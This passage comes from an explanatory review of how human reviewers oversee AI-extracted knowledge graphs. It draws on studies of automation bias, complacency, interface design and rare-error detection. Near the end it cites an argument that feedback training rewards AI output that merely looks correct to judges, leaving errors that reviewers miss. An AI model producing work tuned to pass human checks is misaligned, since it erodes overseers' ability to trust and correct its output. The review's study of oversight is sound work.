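People also rely more on a store when they think it is dependable. Pereira and colleagues describe an experiment by Weis and Wiese (2019) in which participants could rotate an image in their heads or turn a knob that rotated it on the screen. They used the knob less when it worked less well, and when the researchers led them to believe it was less reliable than it was. Storm and Stone (2015) found that saving one list of words helped people remember the next, apparently because they could stop thinking about the first. The benefit disappeared when participants had learned that saving did not always work.

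These two studies concern selection, the decision to use an aid. The warning experiments extend the finding to endorsement, the decision to accept what the aid contains. Participants accepted fewer false entries after learning that their file was not secure.

A newer experiment shows that trust affects people while they are still waiting to use the information. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) gave 320 students the routine task of deciding whether strings of letters were words. The students also had to remember that when certain target words appeared, such as "dune", they should type the word they had learned to pair with each one. In the first session, two groups received reminders of the pairs and a third did not. In the second, the researchers told one group that reminders were certain to appear and another that there was a 50% chance.

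The researchers occasionally interrupted the students to ask what they were thinking about. In the second session, students who knew they would get reminders were thinking about the target words about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those without reminders. The group with a 50% chance of reminders fell in between. In the first session, the groups had not differed reliably, even though two of them had been told to expect reminders. People apparently had to see the reminders work before they stopped rehearsing the words.

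When the reminders appeared as promised, students responded correctly to about three-quarters of the targets, compared with about a quarter for students who never had reminders. When the researchers withheld the reminders, students who had been certain of getting them responded correctly to 15% of the targets, compared with 29% for those who had never expected any. Dupre and Ball treat this last difference as only suggestive, because they calculated that the data were less than three times more likely if the groups truly differed than if they did not. The evidence that reminders people trust change what they think about is much stronger.

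People who know they remember saved material poorly can also blame their memory when they don't recognise an entry. Someone might think, "I don't remember this word, but it's in my file, so I must have typed it." This would explain the students who copied down a word they had no confidence in, although some of them may have thought they were supposed to copy the whole file. Risko and colleagues proposed this reasoning as one cause of missed changes but did not test it separately, so it has less support than the other two explanations.

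### When the reviewer has never read the papers

The participants in the altered-list experiments had all encountered the original words, but a reviewer of the sleep graph may have read few or none of the papers. This affects each of the three explanations differently.

Weaker memory can't explain why a reviewer misses an error in a paper they never read, because they had no memory of it to weaken. Not remembering a finding is then a good reason for missing the error rather than an excuse, since nobody expects to recognise a finding from an unread paper. Belief in the store could make reviewers check more or less, since they may be wary of an AI-built graph, or may trust it because it looks thorough and has a passage attached to every edge.

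The errors also differ. The students' files were right until someone altered them, so the students had to notice a change. A faulty edge has usually been wrong since the system extracted it or merged its terms. An edit history would have shown the students whether their files had changed, but it wouldn't show a reviewer whether an edge matches the paper.

Some people who review a graph are closer to the students. A co-author who read all 100 papers while the system was extracting them remembers the originals, though probably less well if she expected to have the graph later. She might also open the graph months after reading the papers, and Risko and colleagues expect longer delays to make people more vulnerable. The picture-copying experiments, in which nobody read research papers, suggest that she would remember more if she knew from the start that she would have to judge the edges.

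A referee who has not read the papers must rely on knowledge of the field. This probably works somewhat like memory for the theme of a list. A sleep researcher would question an edge stating that caffeine helps people fall asleep faster, but would have little reason to question "walking lowers sleep onset latency", which fits what researchers in the field already believe. The referee is likely to miss errors that make a claim slightly too broad or attach it to a similar measure. General knowledge can also mislead, because a surprising edge may correctly report a surprising result.

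A referee who reads the graph before the manuscript may also count one piece of evidence twice. The students in the second altered-list experiment remembered the extra word but were often wrong about where it had come from. Similarly, a referee might think a claim in the manuscript is well supported because it seems familiar, when it is familiar because the referee has already seen the edge on which the authors based it.

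These experiments support a general prediction that people who judge a graph by reading it will accept most of the false edges that fit the subject, although the 78% figure and the other rates cannot be applied to reviewers. The students missed such entries even though they had a fresh memory of the original. A reviewer without that memory has even less to go on, unless their knowledge of the field happens to cover the point.

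Because of this difference, a warning should also help a referee less than it helped the participants, who could reject false words by comparing the list with what they remembered. If a referee has no memory of the papers and doesn't open them, a warning can make the referee more doubtful, but it can't show which edges to doubt. Suppose that 5 of the 40 edges behind the conclusion about walking are wrong, roughly what a precision of 88% would imply, and that all five look plausible. A warned referee who doubted ten edges at random would, on average, pick about one wrong edge and nine correct ones. To do better, the referee would have to compare the edges with their passages, and sometimes with the rest of the paper. The students had no passages to check, so their results don't show how often a reviewer would check them.

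## Structures people build themselves and structures they are given

The people in the altered-list experiments had typed the lists themselves, whereas a reviewer of the sleep graph receives statements that an AI system has already sorted and connected. This saves the reviewer a lot of searching and reasoning, but it also means they don't make decisions that might have revealed a mistake.

### How a diagram saves work

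Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with sentences that contain the same information. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in one can be worked out from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if the same conclusions are quick and easy to reach from both. A diagram and a list of sentences are often informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a diagram can put related items side by side while a list may scatter them.

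Their first example is a physics problem with two weights, three pulleys and several ropes, in which the solver has to work out how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. Larkin and Simon set out the solution in seven steps and counted 138 items that a solver would have to look at when searching the sentences in order. With a diagram, each step uses only information at the current spot or right next to it, so the solver hardly has to search at all. These figures come from a model of problem-solving, not from observing people, but they show how a diagram can reduce search.

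Part of a diagram's advantage is that it makes it easier to check that something is absent. The first step is valid only if the first weight hangs from a single rope. Someone working from sentences has to read the whole list to rule out a second rope, while someone with the diagram can just look at the weight. That works only if the person who drew the diagram included every rope. A reader who looks at a node in the sleep graph and sees no contrary finding is making the same kind of check, but the graph may be incomplete.

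A diagram can also let people see what they would otherwise have to calculate, if they know what to look for. Larkin and Simon point out that a chess expert sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only separate squares. Similarly, a sleep researcher might notice that a graph has no edges about sleeping pills, which a reader from another field would probably miss.

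Physical objects can save people work in the same way. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, had 18 students solve three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving three objects of different sizes from one arrangement to another. In one version the objects were oranges, and the students had to memorise three rules. In another they were full cups of coffee, and the students had to memorise only one rule. They did not need to memorise the other two, because a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee, and nobody could move a cup that had another on top of it.

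The students solved the coffee version faster, in fewer moves and with fewer errors, and they never broke a rule that was built into the cups. But when asked later, few could state those rules, which they had followed without having to learn.

### What a layout makes hard to see

A layout that makes one question easy can make another hard. Suppose the papers on exercise and sleep include these five invented findings:

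| Exercise | Participants | Time taken to fall asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Evening walking | Over 65, with insomnia | Shorter |
| Evening walking | Over 65, sleep well | No change |
| Yoga | Over 65, with insomnia | Shorter |
| Yoga | Students, sleep well | No change |
| Late-night running | Students, sleep well | Longer |

The schema described earlier has no relation for the absence of an effect, so a graph built with it would contain three edges, all leading to the node for time taken to fall asleep. In the graph, walking and yoga lower this time, and late-night running raises it. A reader can see at a glance which kinds of exercise matter, even if the graph covers 100 papers.

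Suppose the reader asks whether exercise helps people who already sleep well. The table has three rows about such people, and none shows a benefit. The graph can't answer the question because its edges don't record who the participants were.

A graph that stored the missing details would contain the same information as the table, but the reader might still have to follow several edges for each finding to see who took part. Larkin and Simon point out that a diagram lets its maker group related information but doesn't ensure that the maker has grouped what a particular reader needs.

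Diagrams also narrow the interpretations that people consider. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, call this "graphical constraining" and discuss an experiment by Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993) on logic problems with several either/or statements. A diagram with abstract symbols did little to help people solve them. People solved the problems faster and more accurately when the researchers presented them as an electrical circuit with switches, or as a jigsaw, than when they presented them as sentences.

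Scaife and Rogers think the circuit and jigsaw diagrams turned the problem into a simpler one by steering people towards one way of seeing it. They doubt that the diagrams helped people keep track of the alternatives, which Bauer and Johnson-Laird had expected them to do. They add that someone who has formed one interpretation from a diagram is unlikely to form another that is equally plausible.

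This helps when the diagram steers people towards the right interpretation. But suppose an edge in the sleep graph runs from walking to better sleep and comes from a survey. People who sleep well may have more energy for walking. The arrow makes readers less likely to consider that explanation, though the survey paper may well have discussed it.

### Interfaces that display the rules

In *Externalization vs. Internalization*, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2004) studied what happens when software shows people information they could work out for themselves. They gave 30 people a puzzle about carrying blue and yellow balls between boxes in a dish that held at most three. Blue balls could never outnumber yellow ones in the dish or among those left in the boxes. For half the participants, the software greyed out the buttons for any move that would break a rule. For the rest,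 every button looked available, and an illegal move brought up an error message.

Both groups could look up the rules and did so about equally often. They did not differ reliably in how long they took or how many steps they needed. On a test of the rules afterwards, people who had used the greyed-out buttons averaged 6.40 out of 8, while the others averaged 7.33.

The participants solved nine puzzles, with an unrelated ten-minute task before the last three. In those three, people with greyed-out buttons reached dead ends an average of 7.7 times, compared with 1.5 for the others. The scores varied widely, and the difference in dead ends over the whole experiment narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result for knowledge of the rules is more reliable. The error messages also slowed people down, and the delay itself may have encouraged them to think ahead.

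*The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2005) describes a second experiment, with similar puzzles and 32 students. This time the students had to discover the rules themselves. Those with greyed-out buttons later answered an average of 1.0 out of 3 questions about the crucial rules correctly, compared with 1.95 for those without.

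The researchers also told half of each group to work fast and the other half to plan carefully. Among students whose buttons always looked available, those told to plan attempted half as many illegal moves in the first set of puzzles (82 compared with 164) and took more direct routes overall. The instruction made no visible difference to the students with greyed-out buttons. The result is tentative because each combination of software and instruction had only eight students. If it holds more widely, asking a referee to "read the graph carefully" may achieve little when the graph seems to leave nothing to work out.

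Van Nimwegen and Burgos (2005), in *Performance in a planning task*, found a similar pattern in a task that was closer to professional work than puzzles are. They had 43 people schedule conference speakers who needed different room sizes, equipment and lengths of time. When some participants clicked on a speaker, the software turned every suitable slot green. The others had to find suitable slots themselves by comparing the speaker's needs with the rooms.

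Everyone eventually found a workable schedule, and the total time did not differ reliably between the groups. People with green slots started after about 15 seconds, compared with 20 for the others, and made more unnecessary moves (4.3 compared with 2.5 on average). They also changed their minds more often while dragging a speaker to a slot. A green slot was always permitted, but filling it might leave the next speaker without a permitted slot. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by accepting an edge that matches its passage but does not justify the conclusion the authors draw from it.

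Van Nimwegen and Burgos also asked whether people who enjoy demanding mental work would plan more, and found no difference. If the same is true of reviewers, choosing those who enjoy such work would not remove the problem. But the volunteers were students or graduates who mostly enjoyed it, so the experiment could not show much about people who don't.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang and Norman's finding that built-in rules made a puzzle easier. The results probably differ because Zhang and Norman's students had to remember the other rules, so each built-in rule left them less to remember. Van Nimwegen's participants could look up the rules or find them by trial and error, so the display saved them less effort. Across the experiments, people who did not have to work out the rules knew less about them afterwards. Van Nimwegen and Burgos report that in one ball-puzzle experiment this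 difference remained eight months later.

Scaife and Rogers describe a similar result with animation. Students who see a drawing of a ball leaving a curved tube often predict that it will keep curving. In a study by Kaiser and colleagues (1992), students who watched animations of several possible paths always chose the correct, straight path. But when they saw the drawing afterward, they did no better than students who had never seen the animations.

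These experiments show that people learn less about what a display works out for them. All the displayed information was correct, so the experiments don't show whether people accept a display that is wrong.

### When a ready-made structure works better

Some good evidence suggests that people should not always build their own structures. In *Three Experimental Comparisons of Learner-generated versus Author-provided Graphic Organizers*, Stull and Mayer (2006) studied graphic organisers, which are diagrams that show how the ideas in a text fit together. Some learners read a passage with finished organisers, others had to make or complete their own, and a control group did neither. Each experiment had roughly 100 to 160 learners and tested how well they could apply what they had learned to new problems.

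In the first experiment, learners who drew their own organisers from scratch did about as well as those who received finished ones. The researchers suspected that the passage was too hard and the learners didn't know the technique well enough. In the second experiment, they simplified the passage, trained the learners and gave them templates to fill in. Learners with finished organisers scored 7.4 on average, compared with 5.7 for those who filled in templates, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. In a third experiment, with an even easier passage, the averages were 9.2 and 6.0, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind.

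The third result is particularly hard to dismiss because the learners did worse even with training, a template and the simplest passage. Stull and Mayer think that making an organiser used up attention that the learners needed to understand the text. They warn against assuming that people who are visibly doing more are learning more.

Robinson, Katayama and colleagues found the opposite in *Increasing Text Comprehension and Graphic Note Taking Using a Partial Graphic Organizer*. In four experiments, students either studied complete organisers of their course content or filled in the gaps in partial ones that the researchers had prepared. Those who filled in the gaps did better in examinations in all four experiments. Three of the experiments used existing classes, so other differences between the classes may have contributed, but the fourth assigned students at random.

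Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this. Robinson and colleagues' students worked on organisers as part of a course, whereas Stull and Mayer's learners had to fill them in while reading an unfamiliar passage. A partly finished organiser may also take less effort to complete than a template. The results suggest that filling in part of a structure can help people who have the time and attention for it but hinder those who don't.

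A referee with a deadline and 100 unread papers is probably more like Stull and Mayer's learners. Building a graph of the papers before judging the review could leave the referee little attention for the argument, and the graph could easily be worse than the AI system's. A ready-made graph might help the referee understand the subject well enough to question an implausible edge, but only if the graph is good. Stull and Mayer's finished organisers came from people who understood the passage, and learners did not have to look for mistakes in them.

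### Do charts make people believe a claim?

A graph might also influence reviewers simply by looking scientific. The best-known evidence for this effect is a 2014 study by Tal and Wansink. According to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, people who read about a drug believed it was more effective if they also saw a graph or formula, even one that added no new information. The article reports that journals had retracted several of Wansink's other papers over problems such as unreliable data, but not the 2014 study.

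Later experiments give little reason to rely on the finding. Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms. Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017), a page of materials for the study, says they wanted to test another explanation, that the chart may have helped people judge how well the drug worked rather than dazzled them. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as failed and quotes the researchers as saying they could not reproduce the original findings.

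Research on brain scans followed a similar course. In a study by McCabe and Castel, described in UCF's *Psychological Research*, everyone read the same articles on topics such as meditation and creativity, but with different pictures beside them. The researchers reported that people judged the articles more favourably when the picture was a brain scan. Other psychologists repeated the study online with 197 people and found no sign of the effect, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*.

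Neither study tested knowledge graphs, and a large interactive graph might affect people differently from a small picture beside a text. But there is little reason to assume that reviewers will believe a claim just because it appears in a graph. Dragicevic and Jansen's alternative explanation suggests a more ordinary risk, which is that a graph makes a claim easier to understand, and a reviewer who understands it may feel less need to look at the paper. A plain list of clear statements would carry the same risk, so making the graph less attractive would not help.

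### What to expect from a ready-made graph

A reviewer who starts with a finished graph should understand the overall argument faster than one who starts with the papers. The graph should also make some errors easier to find. If one edge represents the claim that yoga shortens the time taken to fall asleep and another represents the claim that yoga lengthens it, both connect the same two nodes, so the reviewer can see the contradiction at once. In the papers, the two claims might be hundreds of pages apart.

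Other errors should be harder to find, because the reviewer has skipped the work that would have exposed them. Someone building the sleep graph by hand would have to decide whether "evening walking" and "walking" should be one node or two, and would probably notice that the papers on walking studied very different people. A reviewer who sees only the node "walking" doesn't have to make that decision. This is a prediction based on experiments with puzzles, schedules and study aids, in which no one had to find errors in a structure made by someone else.

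Missing findings are probably the hardest to notice. A person trying to enter "We saw no such change in participants who slept well" would find that the schema had no relation for it, and would have to change the schema or knowingly leave the finding out. A reviewer who is given the finished graph doesn't see the sentence or the decision to omit it.

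## How effort, past reliability and rare errors affect checking

A reviewer could find many of the faults in the sleep graph by opening the papers, but each check takes time and most find no error. Psychologists have studied how people respond to both problems, mostly by having them copy patterns, fly simulated aircraft or search pictures for hidden objects. A few recent experiments have people work with AI output instead, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

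### The cost of looking

Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006), in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, describe an earlier experiment by Gray and Fu (2004) in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. The channel, day and times of each show appeared in a window five inches below the recorder. One group could always see these details. A second group had to click on grey boxes to see the details underneath. A third group had the same boxes but had to memorise the details before starting.

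People in all three groups could look up the correct details at any time. Those who had memorised them still made the fewest errors, and those who had only the grey boxes did worst. Gray and Fu estimated that glancing down at the details took about half a second, uncovering a box took 1 to 1.5 seconds, and recalling a half-learned detail took half a second to a second. People seem to have used whichever answer came first, although relying on imperfect memory led to more errors and made the experiment take them longer.

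Gray and colleagues followed this up with three experiments in which students copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks, much like the picture-copying task described earlier. Students had to uncover the pattern each time they wanted to see it. In the first experiment, when the pattern appeared at once, they looked 6.4 times per pattern and placed 1.9 blocks correctly after the first look. When they had to wait one second, they looked 4.1 times and placed 2.9 blocks correctly after the first look. In the second, students clicked a button to see the pattern, and shrinking the button from the size of the whole window to a tiny square cut the number of looks from 5.1 to 3.5. The third used six delays of up to 3.2 seconds, and students looked less often as the delay grew.

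The researchers conclude that people choose the quickest method, even if it means remembering more. They call time a "soft" constraint because training or a deliberate policy can override it. A referee who decides in advance to open every link behind the main conclusion is less tempted by the quickest method than one who decides at each edge.

These experiments concern choices that take a few seconds at most, and people may think harder about a choice that takes several minutes. The block-copying software also alerted students when their pattern was wrong and made them fix it, so relying on memory did little harm. A reviewer who accepts a wrong edge gets no such alert. For a reviewer who has never read the papers, the quick alternative to checking the source is judging whether the edge sounds plausible. If small delays matter as much in reviewing a graph, reviewers will use a provenance link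 that shows the passage beside the edge far more than one that opens the first page of a long PDF.

Reporting an error takes effort too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. The figures were labelled as AI suggestions, though the researchers controlled which ones were wrong. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more of the wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

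Checking a figure against a table is close to checking an edge against a passage, so this result applies more directly to reviewers than the block-copying result does. A referee who has to write an explanation for every edge marked wrong has a similar reason to let a doubtful one pass. Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. They had measured these attitudes a week earlier, so the task can't have produced them, but sceptical people may differ in other ways that help them notice mistakes.

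### Relying on an aid that is usually right

Past experience with a system also affects how closely people watch it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed. The share of malfunctions the software detected stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

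After about 20 minutes, people whose software performed steadily were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose software varied in performance. The researchers called this complacency. It disappeared when people only had to watch for malfunctions. They then detected failures very well, regardless of how reliable the software was.

A referee is more like the participants who were also steering, because the referee has to assess a manuscript's argument and statistics as well as its graph. The referee may also relax too early, after finding ten correct edges in a row. Even if 12% of a graph's edges are wrong, ten edges chosen at random will all be right about 28% of the time.

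Complacency means watching too little. People can also follow bad advice when better information is in front of them, which researchers call automation bias. Skitka measured both kinds of mistake in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong advice about another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

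Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never followed it.

These students guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so their trust in it was not especially high. They relied on the aid much more than their stated trust would suggest.

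Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Using the aid was therefore sensible, but acting on its advice without glancing at a gauge on the same screen was a mistake. Checking an edge in a knowledge graph usually takes more than a glance, so skipping the check is more tempting and sometimes more reasonable.

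In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that competing demands on attention are central to both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

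### Missing what is rare

Most of the bags and scans that airport screeners and radiologists check contain nothing dangerous. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) imitated this task by asking people to search cluttered pictures for a target. According to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

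Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people saw the rare target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They had 20 people search for tools among other objects and let half of them change their previous answer.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no changes allowed | Tools missed, changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

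When people could change their answers, the remaining differences were too small to be reliable. People took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. By this account, a reviewer who skims 2,000 edges at a few seconds each is at more risk of missing rare errors than one who spends two minutes comparing an edge with its passage.

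Later research suggests that hasty keypresses are only part of the explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changes. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. The true average shift is probably smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

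The effect was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Reviewers rarely find out whether an edge they accepted was correct, so the effect on them may be weaker. Caruso and colleagues mention recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect largely disappeared without feedback. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and people who could not change their answers still missed three times as many rare tools as common ones.

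In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their idea of a category as examples of it become scarce. A reviewer who has found no serious errors for an hour might start marking harmless wording changes as mistakes.

The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often people find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the rate reported in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, a graph of 2,000 edges would contain about five with a distorted relation. A reviewer who is good at spotting loosely worded edges could still miss one whose relation is reversed.

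Inattention may explain many of these misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If this applies to edges, a reviewer will probably catch fewer errors by checking hundreds of edges in one sitting than by checking them in short sessions.

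### How many planted errors people catch

None of the picture searches required anyone to understand a claim. Experiments with AI-written text and judgements come closer to requiring this, and even specialists miss many errors in them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors the researchers had planted. The physicians did about as well with omissions as with objectively wrong statements.

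That result is mildly encouraging for reviewers worried about missing findings, but omissions may be easier to notice in a short message about one patient, because the physician may know what it should contain. A referee checking a graph of 100 papers would need to know what all 100 reported to notice that a finding was missing.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. About a quarter of their ratings were of planted errors, so errors were far from rare. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this kind of work, the experts would have caught a smaller share of the errors in a set that contained fewer of them.

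People sometimes rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found that, on average, their performance did not improve. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which makes agreement between the two seem like stronger evidence than it is. A reviewer could make both mistakes with a knowledge graph, by dismissing a sound edge because a machine extracted it and by counting agreement with the graph as new evidence when the reviewer's judgement and the graph are based on the same abstract.

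### When a check is worth making

The rule given earlier for deciding whether to check an edge assumed that a check always finds the error. A more realistic version adds q, the chance of catching it. If p is again the chance of error, L the loss from missing it and c the cost of checking, a check pays when

p × L × q > c.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a check takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors. If a missed error would waste an hour, the check saves time on average only when the chance of error is above 3 ÷ (60 × 0.9), or about 5.6%. If a missed error would waste ten hours, the threshold falls to 0.56%. Error rates of 12% and 1% are both within the published range for graphs, so checking may be worthwhile for one graph but not another.

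| Loss if the error gets through | Check pays above | Graph with 12% of edges wrong | Graph with 1% of edges wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5.6% | Check | Skip |
| 600 minutes | 0.56% | Check | Check |

In the more accurate graph, it is sensible to skip checking a background edge, and a reviewer who skips one that turns out to be wrong has been unlucky. Skipping the 40 edges behind the conclusion about walking is over-trust, because checking them would take two hours and save an expected 3.6 hours (40 × 0.01 × 600 × 0.9 = 216 minutes).

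A referee spends time on each check, while the loss from a missed error usually falls on the authors, later researchers or patients. For a referee who considers only their own losses, L is close to zero and almost no check is worth making. From everyone else's point of view, that referee over-trusts the graph, even if they have no mistaken beliefs about it.

The rule also values each edge separately, so it understates what a reviewer can learn from the first few checks. If one edge is missing its age group because the schema had no place for it, others are probably missing theirs for the same reason, and a single three-minute check could reveal dozens of faults. Checking some edges therefore makes sense even when no single check seems worth making under the rule.

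### Why a more accurate graph can be harder to check

Suppose a reviewer judges all 2,000 edges in the sleep graph as accurately as *EduPanel*'s experts judged the ratings of teaching videos, flagging 44% of the wrong edges and 10% of the correct ones. The table compares the results for two graphs.

| | 12% of edges wrong | 1% of edges wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edges | 240 | 20 |
| Wrong edges flagged | 106 | 9 |
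| Correct edges flagged | 176 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 4% |
| Wrong edges missed | 134 | 11 |

The more accurate graph is better to rely on, since it leaves 11 errors undetected instead of 134. But the reviewer who uses it raises 207 objections, 198 of them wrong. Anyone following up those objections would soon have good reason to stop taking them seriously, and might then dismiss the nine that are right.

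The reviewer's skill is the same in both columns, but in practice their effort may also fall. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to exert themselves as the AI they work with becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

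Suppose a journal pays reviewers only for the errors they find. If a three-minute check catches 90% of errors and 12% of edges are wrong, a reviewer finds one error for every 28 minutes of checking. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes about five and a half hours, so the payment per error would have to be 12 times as large to reward the same work. Beck and colleagues' finding about bonuses suggests that even generous payments might not help. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says that even motivated reviewers can judge only a limited amount, and argues that checking very accurate output can cost more than checking poorer output because people miss rare errors so often.

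The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Developers can most easily remove errors that software can detect, such as an edge with no matching passage or one that the schema forbids. An edge that omits a condition stated elsewhere in the paper passes both tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues, about AI-generated research in general, that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive may be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

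In the rule, better extraction lowers p, but it may also lower q for a reviewer who only compares edges with their passages. Suppose 1% of edges are wrong and a three-minute comparison now catches only 30% of the errors, while ten minutes with the full paper catches 90%. For an edge whose failure would waste ten hours, both checks take longer than the time they are expected to save, which is 1.8 minutes for the quick one and 5.4 for the thorough one. For an edge whose failure would force 50 hours of reanalysis, both checks are worth doing, but the quick one saves an expected six minutes more than it takes and the thorough one saves 17. A reviewer of a very accurate graph may therefore do best to leave most edges unchecked and read the full papers behind the few that matter most.

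## What studies of people using AI-made structures have found

Most of the evidence that reviewers will check an AI-built graph too little comes from studies in which people typed lists, solved puzzles or flew simulated aircraft. A few recent studies are closer to a reviewer's work. Participants questioned knowledge graphs through a language model, edited AI-written summaries of research, looked for mistakes in AI reasoning or refereed papers with an AI system's help. Some accepted plainly wrong answers, but others found far more errors with an AI-made display than people who had no such display.

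### Explaining away a wrong answer

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ, a system that lets people ask questions of a knowledge graph in ordinary English. A language model turns each question into a query, a formal search that software runs on the graph. LinkQ shows the results with a written summary and has several displays that should help users catch the model's mistakes. One diagram shows which step the system is working on, another draws the query as nodes and edges, and a table explains each item in the query.

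Participants used Wikidata, a large general-purpose graph, and BRON, a graph about cybersecurity. Neither graph came from an AI system reading papers, so the study concerns mistakes in AI-written queries rather than in the graphs' edges. LinkQ made many of these mistakes in an earlier test with 120 questions, correctly answering 92% of those that compared things but only 54% of those that combined several conditions.

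The researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. They told participants at the start that the tool could make mistakes, showed them an example, and put caution icons beside text the model had written.

Some participants still found reasons to accept wrong answers. When LinkQ answered that *Gladiator* had won the Academy Award for best picture in 2023, one person remembered that the film was old but suggested that its recent sequel might have won. Another asked about security weaknesses in Google Chrome. LinkQ wrongly returned no results, which the participant thought made sense because Chrome probably has a lot of support.

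In the *Gladiator* example, the participant explained away a conflict between the answer and something they knew. Some students in the altered-list experiments may have done the same when they copied down a word they doubted. In the Chrome example, the participant treated an empty result as a finding. A reviewer could make the same mistake when searching the sleep graph for kinds of exercise that don't help people fall asleep. The schema has no relation for the absence of an effect, so the search would return nothing, and the reviewer might conclude that every kind of exercise helps.

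Four participants accepted LinkQ's answers without checking them, seven opened the pages it linked to, and five looked up related facts. For example, they looked up the members of the Black Eyed Peas and the cast of the film *Poseidon* to check that the singer Fergie belonged to both. A participant could be counted in more than one of these groups. People more often accepted answers unchecked when they used the cybersecurity graph. All of them worked in that field, but only three had used the graph before, and some felt they knew too little about it to judge the answers.

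Participants with more experience of knowledge graphs studied the drawing of the query before running it, while those with little experience almost never looked at it. If the query matched the one the experienced participants had in mind, they generally believed the answer, even when it was wrong. One was certain of an answer before seeing it. Checking a query's structure can miss errors, because a query can have the right structure and still search for a different film with the same title. Similarly, a reviewer could confirm that an edge has a sensible relation and direction without noticing that the paper it came from studied only people with insomnia.

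Li and colleagues think the displays made people over-trust LinkQ. They most suspect the diagram of the system's steps, which was also the participants' favourite. Participants said the displays gave them confidence, but nobody used LinkQ without them, so the study can't show that the displays caused the over-trust. People might have excused the same wrong answers in a plain chat window. The group was also small, came from only two organisations, and included three people who had helped design LinkQ.

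Some participants also said they trusted LinkQ more than a chatbot because its answers came from a knowledge graph rather than the model's training. That is sensible when the graph is reliable and the query is right. It would be a weaker reason to trust the sleep graph, because a language model extracted the edges too.

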